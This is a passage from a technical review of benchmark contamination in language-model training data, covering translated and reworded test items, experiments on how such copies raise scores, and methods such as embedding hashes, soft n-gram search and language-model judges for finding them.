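The obvious remedy for translated test items is to put the corpus and the benchmark into the same language before hashing them. A builder can translate either one, but translating the benchmark takes far less compute. *MultiSynt/MT* used 3.1 million GPU-hours to produce about 2.2 trillion tokens with its larger translation models. At that rate, translating the 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual data prepared for *K2-Horizon* into English would take roughly 2.6 million GPU-hours. Translating the 14,042 test questions of MMLU into 16 languages would take about 30 GPU-hours, assuming 100 tokens per question. Adding these translations to the index would not slow the search much.

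The difficulty is that translators choose different words. Somebody who translated the Greek baker item back into English might write:

> A baker makes 12 loaves every morning and sells 9 of them by noon. How many remain?

This is an excellent translation, but it keeps none of the original's six 13-grams and only three of its eleven 8-grams. If two translators agree on each word 80% of the time, independently of the other words, about 5% of 13-grams and about a third of 5-grams will match. Translating before matching therefore needs either short n-grams, which bring false matches, or multilingual embeddings, which don't require the same words.

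Exact matching works again if the test and the training data come from the same translation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that 175 of their 450 Greek logic items (38.9%) shared a 13-gram with the training data. Both sets came from one Greek version of ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles. The program that built the test had checked other sources for overlap but not this one, because the developers assumed they had used it only for testing. In a larger draw from the same collection, they had to discard 782 of 1,326 items.

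The training data also included the English originals of many Greek questions, so a Greek search alone would have been incomplete. The same 13-gram check between the English half of the data and the two English tests found no matches.

A builder who knows which system translated part of a corpus can search that part for test items by translating the benchmark with the same system. One of the systems used for *MultiSynt/MT* translates each sentence separately, so a repeated sentence should get the same translation wherever it occurs, if the settings stay the same. But the corpus has three translations of its documents for languages such as Swedish and German, and each would need its own version of the benchmark.

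A search can find many translated test items without any new translation if its list of benchmarks includes published translations. *Apertus 1.5* describes a search of its fine-tuning data for 595 benchmarks, in which most of the true matches were in multilingual datasets. The search flagged 9,114 samples in one of these, PangeaInstruct. The team read 100 of them at random and judged about 71% to be real benchmark translations, which suggests a total between 5,700 and 7,300. Such a list would not include translations that nobody has published as a benchmark.

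Builders who translate a corpus themselves can search the English source for test items first, which covers every target language at once. The *MultiSynt/MT* team did this, but removed the matches only for a controlled experiment, which ruled out contamination of the source as the reason for its models' good scores. The team left the matches in the corpus it released because it considered the risk low. Builders usually can't search the source of pages that somebody else translated, because they have only the translation.

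## Do the copies that hashing misses raise scores?

The harm from a missed copy depends on whether the model learns the test item's wording, its answer, or a method for solving similar problems. Scores rise a great deal when researchers train models heavily on reworded test items. When reworded items appear at rates closer to those in a real corpus, scores still rise on some benchmarks, but there is less evidence and the results are mixed.

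### Training on nothing but reworded items

In their 2023 experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a reworded version of the MMLU test and then gave it the original questions. They did the same with GSM8K, and used Code Llama, a programming model, for HumanEval:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3% | 82.0% |
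| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| Code Llama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Code Llama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Training on the unchanged test items raised all of these scores to 100%. Training on translations also raised scores. The 13B model scored 80.9% on MMLU after training on a Chinese version, and its programming counterpart scored 48.2% on HumanEval after training on solutions translated into C.

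In a variant of the MMLU experiment, Yang and colleagues reworded the questions but left the answer options unchanged. The 13B model then reached 89.9%, four points higher than when they reworded both. Familiar options therefore helped a little, but most of the gain didn't depend on them.

A 10-gram search found none of the reworded MMLU questions that Yang and colleagues checked, so a training set can pass such a search and still raise a score by 31 points. But the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Llama 2 trained on the reworded MMLU test 16 times, with no other text in between, whereas test items are a tiny share of a real corpus. The experiment also had no held-out questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the answers and how much from improving at the subjects.

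### How much an altered copy adds to memory

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the effect of altered copies more finely in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each and hid half of them in a collection of books with 8.8 million tokens. Each hidden passage appeared once in its original form and nine times in altered form. After training a model on the books, they measured how well they could tell the hidden passages from the others using the probabilities the model gave to their tokens. They then calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same result.

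This gives each altered copy a value, ρ. An exact copy has a ρ of 1, and an altered copy with a ρ of 0.5 adds half as much to the model's memory of the original. These are the values for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model:

| Altered copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10% replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15% replaced with plausible ones | 0.52 |
| 15% replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
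| 50% replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Three other models gave similar results, with ρ between 0.60 and 0.65 for 10% replacement and between 0.13 and 0.19 for 50%.

The rows for light edits are the most worrying for n-gram searches. Replacing 15 of 100 tokens at regular intervals hides a copy from a 13-gram search, but the copy should still add about half as much to memorization as an exact one, since Shilov and colleagues found that the positions of the replacements made little difference.

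Paraphrases keep a passage's meaning but add much less to memorization. All of them add less than a copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random, which damages the meaning. Among the paraphrases, ρ is higher for those that share more text with the original. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept an average of 29 of the original's 97 four-token runs, and Llama 3's kept about 8. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mostly memorize particular tokens and that meaning plays a limited role. They add that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

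Shilov and colleagues also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a training corpus whose builders had already removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, about 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 token edits. They chose these passages for being highly repetitive, and some came from Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow the same template, so the counts don't show how many altered copies a typical test item has.

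Memorizing wording also doesn't necessarily raise scores, and the hidden passages had no answers to get right. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With about 100 copies, scores on the original problems jumped. But when they reworded the problems and kept the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%, about the same as without any contamination.

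Differences between the models may explain why this seems to contradict the large gains in the Llama 2 experiment. Llama 2 could already recognise a reworded question, while the small models could hardly solve any competition problem they had not memorised. Reworded copies probably raise scores more for a capable model, so results from tiny models may understate the effect.

### Seen and unseen halves

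Spiesberger and colleagues added held-out questions, which the 2023 experiment lacked. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. If fine-tuning teaches the model only the answers to particular questions, its score should rise only on the half whose copies or duplicates it saw.

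Spiesberger and colleagues also gave the models a control benchmark from a related field. If a model has become better at reasoning in general, its control score should rise too. They call it shallow generalization when scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control.

The benchmarks were MuSR, which consists of reasoning problems told as stories, and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and the Python exercises of MBPP. Their controls were detective puzzles (TrueDetective), school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and HumanEval:

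| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
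| **MBPP:** none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies and semantic duplicates of MuSR problems raised Olmo 3's scores by about the same amount. Scores rose as much on the half of the problems it hadn't seen as on the half it had, so the model had evidently learned how to solve MuSR problems rather than memorized their answers.

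Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions in the training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that a better teacher model produced larger gains. Some of the improvement that seems to come from the duplicate problems may therefore come from their solutions.

Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic. Training on paraphrases raised scores on the seen half by 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and two other kinds of duplicate also made no clear difference. Training on puzzles with shuffled clues, substituted categories and changed wording lowered scores on both halves by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the combined changes made the training puzzles too different from the test. ZebraLogic is also a poor test of the effect because about half of its puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data, so some of the "unseen" items were not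 new to the model.

Of the three benchmarks, MBPP is the only one where exact copies acted mainly like leaked answers, raising scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by seven to nine points, but these gains are less certain than those on MuSR because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The duplicates also raised scores on the HumanEval control by nearly 12 points. This looks like a broader improvement in programming, which does not fit the definition of shallow generalization.

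Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether text on the same topic would raise scores as much as duplicates did by training Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were closest to the test items. MuSR and MBPP scores barely changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%. The comparison is weak for MuSR because the corpus contained nothing like its problems, and the highest similarity was only about 0.4.

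### A run at an estimated natural rate

In these experiments, the model trained on little besides copies or duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore mixed duplicates with ordinary fine-tuning data, and based the rate on their MBPP results. About 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% by similarity to an MBPP item were semantic duplicates of it. These made up about 4 in 10,000 of all the texts.

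They made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems and put these 500 texts among 9,500 ordinary examples. A clean run used 10,000 ordinary examples, and a third run used exact copies in place of the duplicates. These are the scores on the 125 unseen problems after ten passes through the data:

| Model | Clean run | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
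| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen half of the problems by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and on the seen half by 13 to 17 points. All these increases were statistically significant. For the Qwen models, exact copies and semantic duplicates had about the same effect on unseen problems.

The result for Olmo 3 is the least reliable. After five passes, its clean and contaminated runs were indistinguishable on the unseen problems. By the tenth, the clean run had dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. The evidence from the Qwen models is better because their clean runs improved during training, and the contaminated runs already scored well above them after five passes.

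The control, TrueDetective, can't show that the improvement was shallow, because Olmo 3 started at 28.3% on it and guessing gets about 24%. A model that weak on the control could become much better at MuSR-style reasoning without its score on the control changing. The contaminated Qwen3 did improve slightly on TrueDetective.

The rate is also open to doubt. It comes from MBPP, where duplicates are common, while MuSR has no known duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus. If each of the roughly 420 MBPP items had duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000, and no text duplicated more than one item, duplicates would make up 17% of the training data. Either many texts duplicate several similar exercises, or the estimate is too high. In the MuSR run, duplicates made up 5% of the data, and over ten passes the model encountered versions of each seen problem 40 times. This is far more realistic than training only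 on test items, but calling it "natural" is an overstatement.

### How quickly contamination fades

The models in these runs took the test straight after training on the duplicates. A test item on a web page usually appears much earlier in training and is followed by a great deal of other text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied the effect of this later training, using exact copies of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

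Bordt and colleagues measured training in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, a guideline of about 20 tokens for each of a model's parameters. At one Chinchilla, four copies of a question raised the accuracy of a model with 1.6 billion parameters from 52% to 68%. But most recent models train for much longer. When they put the questions into the second Chinchilla of a small model's training and then trained it for five more, the advantage disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

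The gain also faded in a larger model, OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Four copies of each question raised its scores by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had gone after another 13% of the model's remaining training. No clear advantage remained on two of the four benchmarks, and an advantage of about 2 points remained on the other two.

Models needed new text to forget the contaminated questions. When Bordt and colleagues had a small model reread the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on those questions levelled off above zero. Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, even better than when the copies came near the end.

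A model can also appear to have forgotten more than it has. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests into the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. By the end of that training, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then trained both on the benchmarks' separate practice questions, which contained no test items. The contaminated models again scored higher than the clean ones, nearly always by more than 2 points.

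After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, the new advantage appeared only on the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the test items partly served as good practice material in the right format. The gaps are small, and their error margins don't include variation between training runs.

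Fine-tuning doesn't always bring memorised items back. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on the MATH practice problems, those that had been trained on more than ten copies of the test became worse at predicting its solutions. The fine-tuning apparently overwrote what these models had memorised.

These studies of forgetting all used exact copies, so it is unknown how fast the effect of reworded copies fades. Bordt and colleagues left out reworded questions because they thought their models were too small to make much use of them. The effect may fade faster than that of exact copies, because a paraphrase leaves a weaker memory of the wording. But it may also last longer, because every similar problem gives the model more practice in the method of solution. Spiesberger and colleagues also found semantic duplicates of MBPP items in every dataset they searched, from web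 text to data for the final stages of training. Bordt and colleagues found copies spread out like this the hardest to forget, and copies in the last stages are followed by little new text.

### Contamination or ordinary learning?

A duplicate that teaches a model a method is not clearly a problem. Yang and colleagues count reworded test items as contamination because training on them distorts scores. They are less sure about their pair of GSM8K age problems, which use different numbers.

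In the test problem, Emil is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's, and the question asks for the sum of the father's and brother's ages now. In five years they will be 48 and 12, so they are now 43 and 7, and the answer is 50. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Fourteen years from now they will be 60 and 15, so they are now 46 and 1, and the answer is 47. If *T* is the age that Emil or Diane will reach in *d* years, the answer to both problems is

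$2T + \dfrac{T}{2} - 2d$

A model that has only memorised the answer 47 gets Emil's problem wrong. The small models that memorised the MATH test likewise scored zero when Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers. A model that does better on Emil's problem after training on Diane's must have learned at least some of the method. Pupils also learn methods from similar exercises, which make up most of a typical textbook.

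Yang and colleagues worry that a model could memorise the steps for this one arrangement of ages and fail when a problem departs from the pattern. Its GSM8K score would still show how well it does on GSM8K, but would be a misleading measure of its mathematical ability. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly worry that a higher score on held-out MuSR problems may not mean better reasoning elsewhere.

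Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may not need models that can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem if they can train them on every common kind. A model that has practised all the tasks people give it is useful even if it generalizes poorly. But they say developers should then state openly that the test is no longer separate from the training data. They add that a model that has learned from many familiar examples may still fail on new kinds of problem.

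The disagreement is partly about what a score is for. Someone choosing a model to write short Python functions has little reason to mind that it was trained on exercises like those in MBPP, but someone who treats the score as evidence of general reasoning needs to know whether the gains carry over to other tests. The results on that are mixed. Gains carried over from MBPP to HumanEval, and partly carried over after reinforcement learning, but the MuSR control was too hard to show whether they did.

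Rewording a test and looking for a drop in the score does not reliably show whether copies in the training data raised the score in a particular case. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer the original wording correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but in many other cases do the reverse. Some of what looks like memorised wording may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to phrasing.

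The two views require different filters, and a search for shared strings implements neither. If only the same question in other words counts as contamination, a filter should remove paraphrases and translations but keep Diane's problem. This would remove little training data, because ordinary exercises would stay. If anything that teaches the solution counts, the filter should also remove Diane's problem and every harder problem that includes the test item as a special case. For easy benchmarks, this would remove a large share of the exercises from which a model learns arithmetic or programming.

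Olmo 3's score on unseen MuSR problems rose by 20 points because it had been trained on other problems from the same benchmark, though not on duplicates of the unseen ones. A filter that compares training texts with test items one at a time would let through any new problems of the same type. Preventing such gains would require removing all problems of that type. Spiesberger and colleagues instead recommend publishing the benchmark score alongside a control score from a related test on which the model does well above chance.

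## What finds reworded copies, and at what cost?

A search for paraphrases has to compare something other than strings. The smallest change to the earlier methods is to keep the hash but change its input. SimHash usually hashes a text's word counts, but its random hyperplanes work on any vector, so it can hash an embedding of the text instead.

### Hashing embeddings

An embedding consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

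Random hyperplanes reduce these vectors to bits, as in SimHash. When the vectors record only which words occur, the codes of the baker item and its paraphrase about a bakery agree on about 62% of their bits. An embedding model that gave the two texts a cosine similarity of 0.9 would raise the agreement to 86%.

The codes take up much less space than the embeddings and are much faster to compare. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the vectors for a billion passages take up about 8 TB, while 64-bit codes for them take up 8 GB. *A Survey on Deep Text Hashing* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for comparison speed, by which comparing two of these codes is about 2,000 times as fast as comparing two of the vectors. The codes don't reduce the computation needed to produce the embeddings.

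Similar texts rarely get identical codes, so a program has to look up every code that differs from the query in at most *r* bits. For codes of *b* bits, the number of lookups is

$\sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{b}{k}$

With 64 bits, this comes to 2,081 lookups for *r* = 2 and 5.1 billion for *r* = 8. He and colleagues describe a remedy that resembles banding. The program cuts each code into four 16-bit parts. If two codes differ in at most 8 bits, at least one pair of corresponding parts differs in at most 2 bits. Searching the four parts separately takes 548 lookups, and the program then compares the full codes of the candidates it finds.

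Short random codes are imprecise. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 differs in 9 of 64 bits on average, so a search within 8 bits finds it only about 40% of the time. Developers can use longer codes, or train the hyperplanes on examples to make the codes fit the texts better.

*SemHash-LLM* describes a system that trains 64 hyperplanes so that similar embeddings get similar codes, no two hyperplanes are redundant, and each bit takes both values about equally often. The training aims to make two embeddings agree on each bit with probability (1 + cos θ)/2. If it succeeds, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 should differ in about 3 bits, instead of about 9 with random hyperplanes.

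On 100 GB of web text, the complete system scored 91 out of 100 for removing duplicates, compared with 61 for ordinary MinHash and 48 for SimHash. Without the learned hash, it scored 79. The test covered five kinds of duplicate: pages in a common template, heavily copied documents, short texts with altered characters, documents contained in longer ones, and widely copied fragments. It had no category for paraphrases or translations. The system might reject paraphrase matches that its learned hash has found, because a later stage applies a weighted MinHash to runs of five characters.

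The comparison by Mao and colleagues is more relevant. In it, hashes of embeddings did better on rewritten content than hashes of wording. Their two embedding hashes both use the same ready-made model, BGE, but turn its vectors into bits in different ways.

Any such hash can only preserve the similarity that the embedding encodes, so it inherits the embedding's errors. If a model gives a question and its Chinese translation unrelated vectors, their codes will be unrelated too. If it gives nearly the same vector to the baker item and the version with 8 in place of 9, their codes will match even though the answers differ.

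### Soft n-gram search

Another approach keeps the n-gram search but lets each word match words of similar meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The program gives every word a vector and searches the corpus for sequences whose words are similar to those of the query, in the same order.

If each word in a ten-word phrase can be kept or replaced with any of five acceptable substitutes, the phrase has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. The program avoids listing them all by working from left to right. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. It extends the rest with words similar to "gold", drops every pair that doesn't occur, and continues with "medal". Most combinations of substitutes never occur in real text,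 so the list stays fairly short. With this and two other shortcuts, the number of lookups grows by a factor of 2.3 for each extra word, compared with 5.2 without them.

To score a match, the program takes the cosine $c_i$ between each word of the query and the corresponding word in the corpus, and combines them as

$1 - \log_{\beta}\left(\sum_i (\beta^{1-c_i} - 1) + 1\right), \quad \beta = 10^4$

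The score is close to the lowest cosine, but falls a little further with each additional difference. If only one word differs, the score is that word's cosine. If two words differ and each has a cosine of 0.7, the score is 0.63, and with three it is 0.59. The program also allows inserted and deleted words, with small penalties for uninformative ones such as "the".

To look for contamination, Yoneda and colleagues split each test item into overlapping runs of 10 tokens and flagged the item if at least 80% of the runs had a match scoring 0.6 or more. The version of the baker item with "rolls", "nine" and "midday" has no 5-gram in common with the original. If each word is a token, this version has nine runs, of which eight include two of the changed words and one includes all three. If each replacement also has a cosine of 0.7 with the original word, the eight runs with two changed words match.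 That is 89% of the runs, so the search flags the item.

The program would almost certainly miss the paraphrase about a bakery, because the facts are in a different order. It also works word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

Yoneda and colleagues tested the method on 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. An exact search flagged 338 of them, and the soft search flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches, a precision of 81%. For 18 of the 29, the corpus had the same question with small changes, and for the other 11 it had the same question with different numbers. For example, one MATH problem is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus had the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution.

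The soft search therefore raised the number of contaminated items by about 9%. Some of the 18 small changes were only inserted commas, which normalisation would also have handled. The search can't find reworded items with a new sentence structure, so the modest gain doesn't show that reworded items are rare.

Similarly worded phrases also don't always mean the same thing. In a search for "olympics gold medalist", the program gave "olympics silver medalist" a score of 84.8% and "olympic gold medallist" only 82.0%. Matching by wording is useful for finding test problems whose numbers have been changed, but somebody has to read the matches.

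### Why no single similarity threshold works

Embeddings of whole passages don't depend on word order in this way. The simplest search embeds every test item and every training passage, and flags any pair whose cosine exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues tried this on the MMLU pairs that had defeated the 10-gram search, using two embedding models and a threshold of 0.5. The last column of F1 scores is for their own method, which adds a language model as a judge:

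| MMLU questions | Multi-QA embeddings | Multilingual embeddings | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, reworded | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Sociology, reworded | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| US history, reworded | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| Algebra, in Chinese | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |

The Multi-QA model did well on English and failed on Chinese, while the multilingual model did well on everything except reworded history questions, where it scored 0.111. A search would get that score if it found six of the 100 reworded questions and raised two false alarms. The low score is odd because the same model found nearly all of the history questions in Chinese. Yang and colleagues don't explain it, so the score may reflect a quirk of the model or a mistake in the experiment.

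Their comparison of different questions within each subject is better evidence against using one threshold for all subjects. Algebra questions resemble one another much more than sociology questions do, so even unrelated algebra questions get high similarities. A threshold of 0.4 would flag many of these unrelated pairs, and raising it to 0.8 would solve that problem but miss reworded sociology questions.

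Thresholds don't carry over from one embedding model to another. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for HumanEval's programming tasks at 0.6 for one model and 0.9 for another. Spiesberger and colleagues used one embedding model to find their confirmed MBPP duplicates. When they tried UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, on the same duplicates with a threshold of 0.8, it removed only 0.20% of them.

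With that other model, the share of real duplicates among the closest 0.1% of training texts for each item rose with similarity, from almost none at the low end of the range to between 60% and 85% above a cosine of 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag a fair number of texts that aren't duplicates and miss the duplicates that score below it.

High embedding similarity often means only that two texts are of the same kind. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for ZebraLogic puzzles, most of the close matches that weren't exact copies were ordinary logic puzzles of the same type, and far easier. Still, in most of their comparisons with artificial duplicates, the cosine similarity of embeddings separated duplicates from other texts better than Jaccard similarity or n-gram overlap, which measure shared strings.

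Some dataset builders use a high similarity threshold alone. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, compared their corpus of mathematical web pages with four benchmarks. They removed every document whose cosine similarity with a test question or answer was above 0.9. These made up less than 0.002% of the corpus's 101 million documents, or at most about 2,000.

Such a small number is hard to interpret. Most of the source datasets had already been decontaminated, so there may have been little left to find. The search may also have missed copies, because the team compared questions with whole documents. The embedding of a long page represents the page as a whole, so if the page discusses twenty problems, its embedding may not be close to that of any one of them. Splitting pages into shorter passages would avoid this but would require many more vectors. The Spiesberger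 team embedded passages of 50 to 2,048 tokens.

### Asking a language model to judge

Yang and colleagues use a language model instead of a similarity threshold to identify reworded copies. For each test item, their program retrieves the *k* training texts with the most similar embeddings. It then puts the item and each retrieved text into a fixed prompt and has a strong language model, such as GPT-4, judge whether the text might be a rewording of the item. A reworded copy only has to rank among the top *k* to be checked.

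In the MMLU test, the judge raised no false alarms. Its F1 scores on reworded English questions mean that it found 89 to 94 of the 100 in each subject. On HumanEval, its F1 was between 0.974 and 0.995, including on tasks translated into C and JavaScript, where the better embedding model scored below 0.8. But these tests used prepared pairs, so they give little evidence of how often the first step would fail to retrieve a copy from a large corpus.

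On real training data, the method found much more than string searches had. In 2.4 GB of StarCoder's training data, it found rewordings of 26 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (15.9%). Zhou and colleagues found only three leaked HumanEval tasks when they searched StarCoder's full data in each programming language with MinHash. The method also found rewordings of 21 HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples that an OpenAI model generated. A model asked to invent programming exercises tends to produce familiar ones, so rewordings can appear even if nobody copied the benchmark.

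Some of these matches can be disputed for the same reason as other semantic duplicates. In one pair, the task in both texts is to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, an exercise many people have come up with independently. The counts show that GPT-4 classified the tasks as equivalent, but not that anyone had reworded the benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with their own hand labels for 190 pairs. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled exact or equivalent, the two categories that include reworded copies. Most of its misses were cases where the test item was only part of the training problem. It missed 16.5% of these for MBPP, which is about half its miss rate for CodeForces. A judge that recognises reworded questions well may therefore still undercount broader kinds of duplicate.

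The result also depends on how many texts are retrieved, which is why the two CodeForces figures, 28.4% and 75.9%, are so far apart. The larger search produced up to 234,000 pairs for only 468 problems.

To make judging cheaper, the team trained two smaller models, each on about 13,000 pairs labeled by the original judge. The MBPP model had about 98% precision and 89% recall, slightly better than the CodeForces model. These figures measure agreement with the original judge, so a duplicate that the judge tends to overlook could count as a correct rejection.

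### Why retrieval has to come first

Skipping the embeddings and giving every passage in the corpus to the judge would be expensive, and it would also fail because duplicates are so rare.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of duplicates and wrongly accepts 1% of other passages. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 passages for MBPP. At that rate, a million passages include 400 duplicates of a test item. The judge finds 360 of them but also accepts 9,996 passages that aren't duplicates, so its precision is 3.5%.

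The same estimate implies that about 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages are duplicates. If the program first retrieves those 1,000 passages, the judge checks 400 duplicates and 600 other texts, a thousandth as many passages as before. With the same accuracy, it still finds 360 duplicates but accepts only six of the other texts, for a precision of 98%.

Retrieval helps less when copies are very rare. Suppose a corpus of a billion passages has one reworded copy of the baker item. Judging every passage would produce about 10 million false alarms. Suppose instead that the program retrieves 100 passages, including the copy. The judge has a 90% chance of finding the copy and will accept one other passage on average, so about half of what it flags is wrong.

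False positives add up across a benchmark, so a published contamination rate needs a measured false positive rate or a second check of the flagged pairs.

### What the searches cost

Embedding the corpus takes the most computation. The Spiesberger team embedded 260 GB of text in about two days on eight H100 processors, or roughly 380 processor-hours. Nearly all of that text was a 1% sample of the data for Olmo 3's base model. At the same speed, the full data would take about 38,000 processor-hours, or 200 days on those eight processors, which the team says its budget did not allow. A company that trains large models could afford it much more easily.

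Soft n-gram search needs a large disk instead of graphics processors. Yoneda and colleagues indexed 6.7 TB of text in 54 hours on one machine with 1 TB of memory. The index took up 21.6 TB. Embedding that much text at the speed above would take almost 10,000 processor-hours. Half of their test searches finished within 0.09 seconds and 95% within 0.28 seconds. At 0.09 seconds per search, checking 40 ten-token runs from each of MMLU's 14,042 questions one after another would take about 14 hours.

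Once either index exists, checking a new benchmark takes little extra computation, because a program only has to embed or look up the new questions. The same is true of the exact-string indexes that Xu and colleagues built. The judge, however, has to assess a new set of passages for every benchmark. With 100 retrieved passages per question, MMLU alone would require 1.4 million judgments.

### When outsiders cannot see the corpus

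All of these methods require the training corpus, which most companies keep private. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) propose that developers publish a compact record of their training data, so that anyone can check for particular strings without access to the text. Their version uses a Bloom filter, so it doesn't reveal where a string occurs or what surrounds it.

*StarCoder* (2023) describes such a filter, built from 50-character strings in the model's training data. It takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data. The filter doesn't exclude common or generic code, so a search index of the full dataset is also available for following up a match.

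Like other searches for exact 50-character strings, the filter can miss reworded copies. If the corpus contained only the light edit of the baker item, an outsider would almost certainly conclude that the item was absent. A paraphrase would be even harder to detect.

### Testing the model instead

An outsider with no record of the corpus can only test the model. One common method is to give the model the first part of a test item and check whether it continues word for word. Yang and colleagues point out that neither result proves much. A model may complete a predictable sentence it has never seen, and a model trained on a reworded item need not produce the original wording. The models that Yao and colleagues trained on translated MMLU questions, for example, gained points on the English test but hardly ever reproduced its answer options.

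Braun reviews several other tests, all of which have trouble with paraphrases. Some benchmark authors include a canary, a unique random string, in their files and later check whether a model was trained on it. This works only if they add the canary before publication, and anyone who rewords a question is likely to leave it out.

Another test uses the order of the questions. A model trained on a benchmark file should assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Without such exposure, the published order would be more probable than all of 99 random shuffles only 1 time in 100. This reasoning is statistically sound, but the test detects the file as a whole. According to Braun, it misses items that were paraphrased, reformatted or added to the training data one at a time.

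Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model gives to its words. In a study Braun cites, these tests did barely better than chance on the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. This is probably because the models saw most texts about once and because near-duplicates make it hard to distinguish texts inside the corpus from those outside it.

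Better results in other studies often came from a flaw in the comparison. The texts from the training data were older than the texts from outside it, so a classifier could separate the two groups by topic and style without using the model.

Braun tried to detect a model's familiarity with a text from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The method trains a simple classifier to separate benchmark items from comparable new ones, then subtracts what surface differences between the two sets could explain. One result looked significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction. The method also detected no contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with exact copies. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases leave a much weaker memory of the original wording,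 so the method is unlikely to do better on them.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions doesn't depend on wording. Braun describes GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic questions matched to GSM8K by how often people solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. If a model does clearly better on the old questions than on the new ones, it has probably seen the old ones in some form, possibly reworded.

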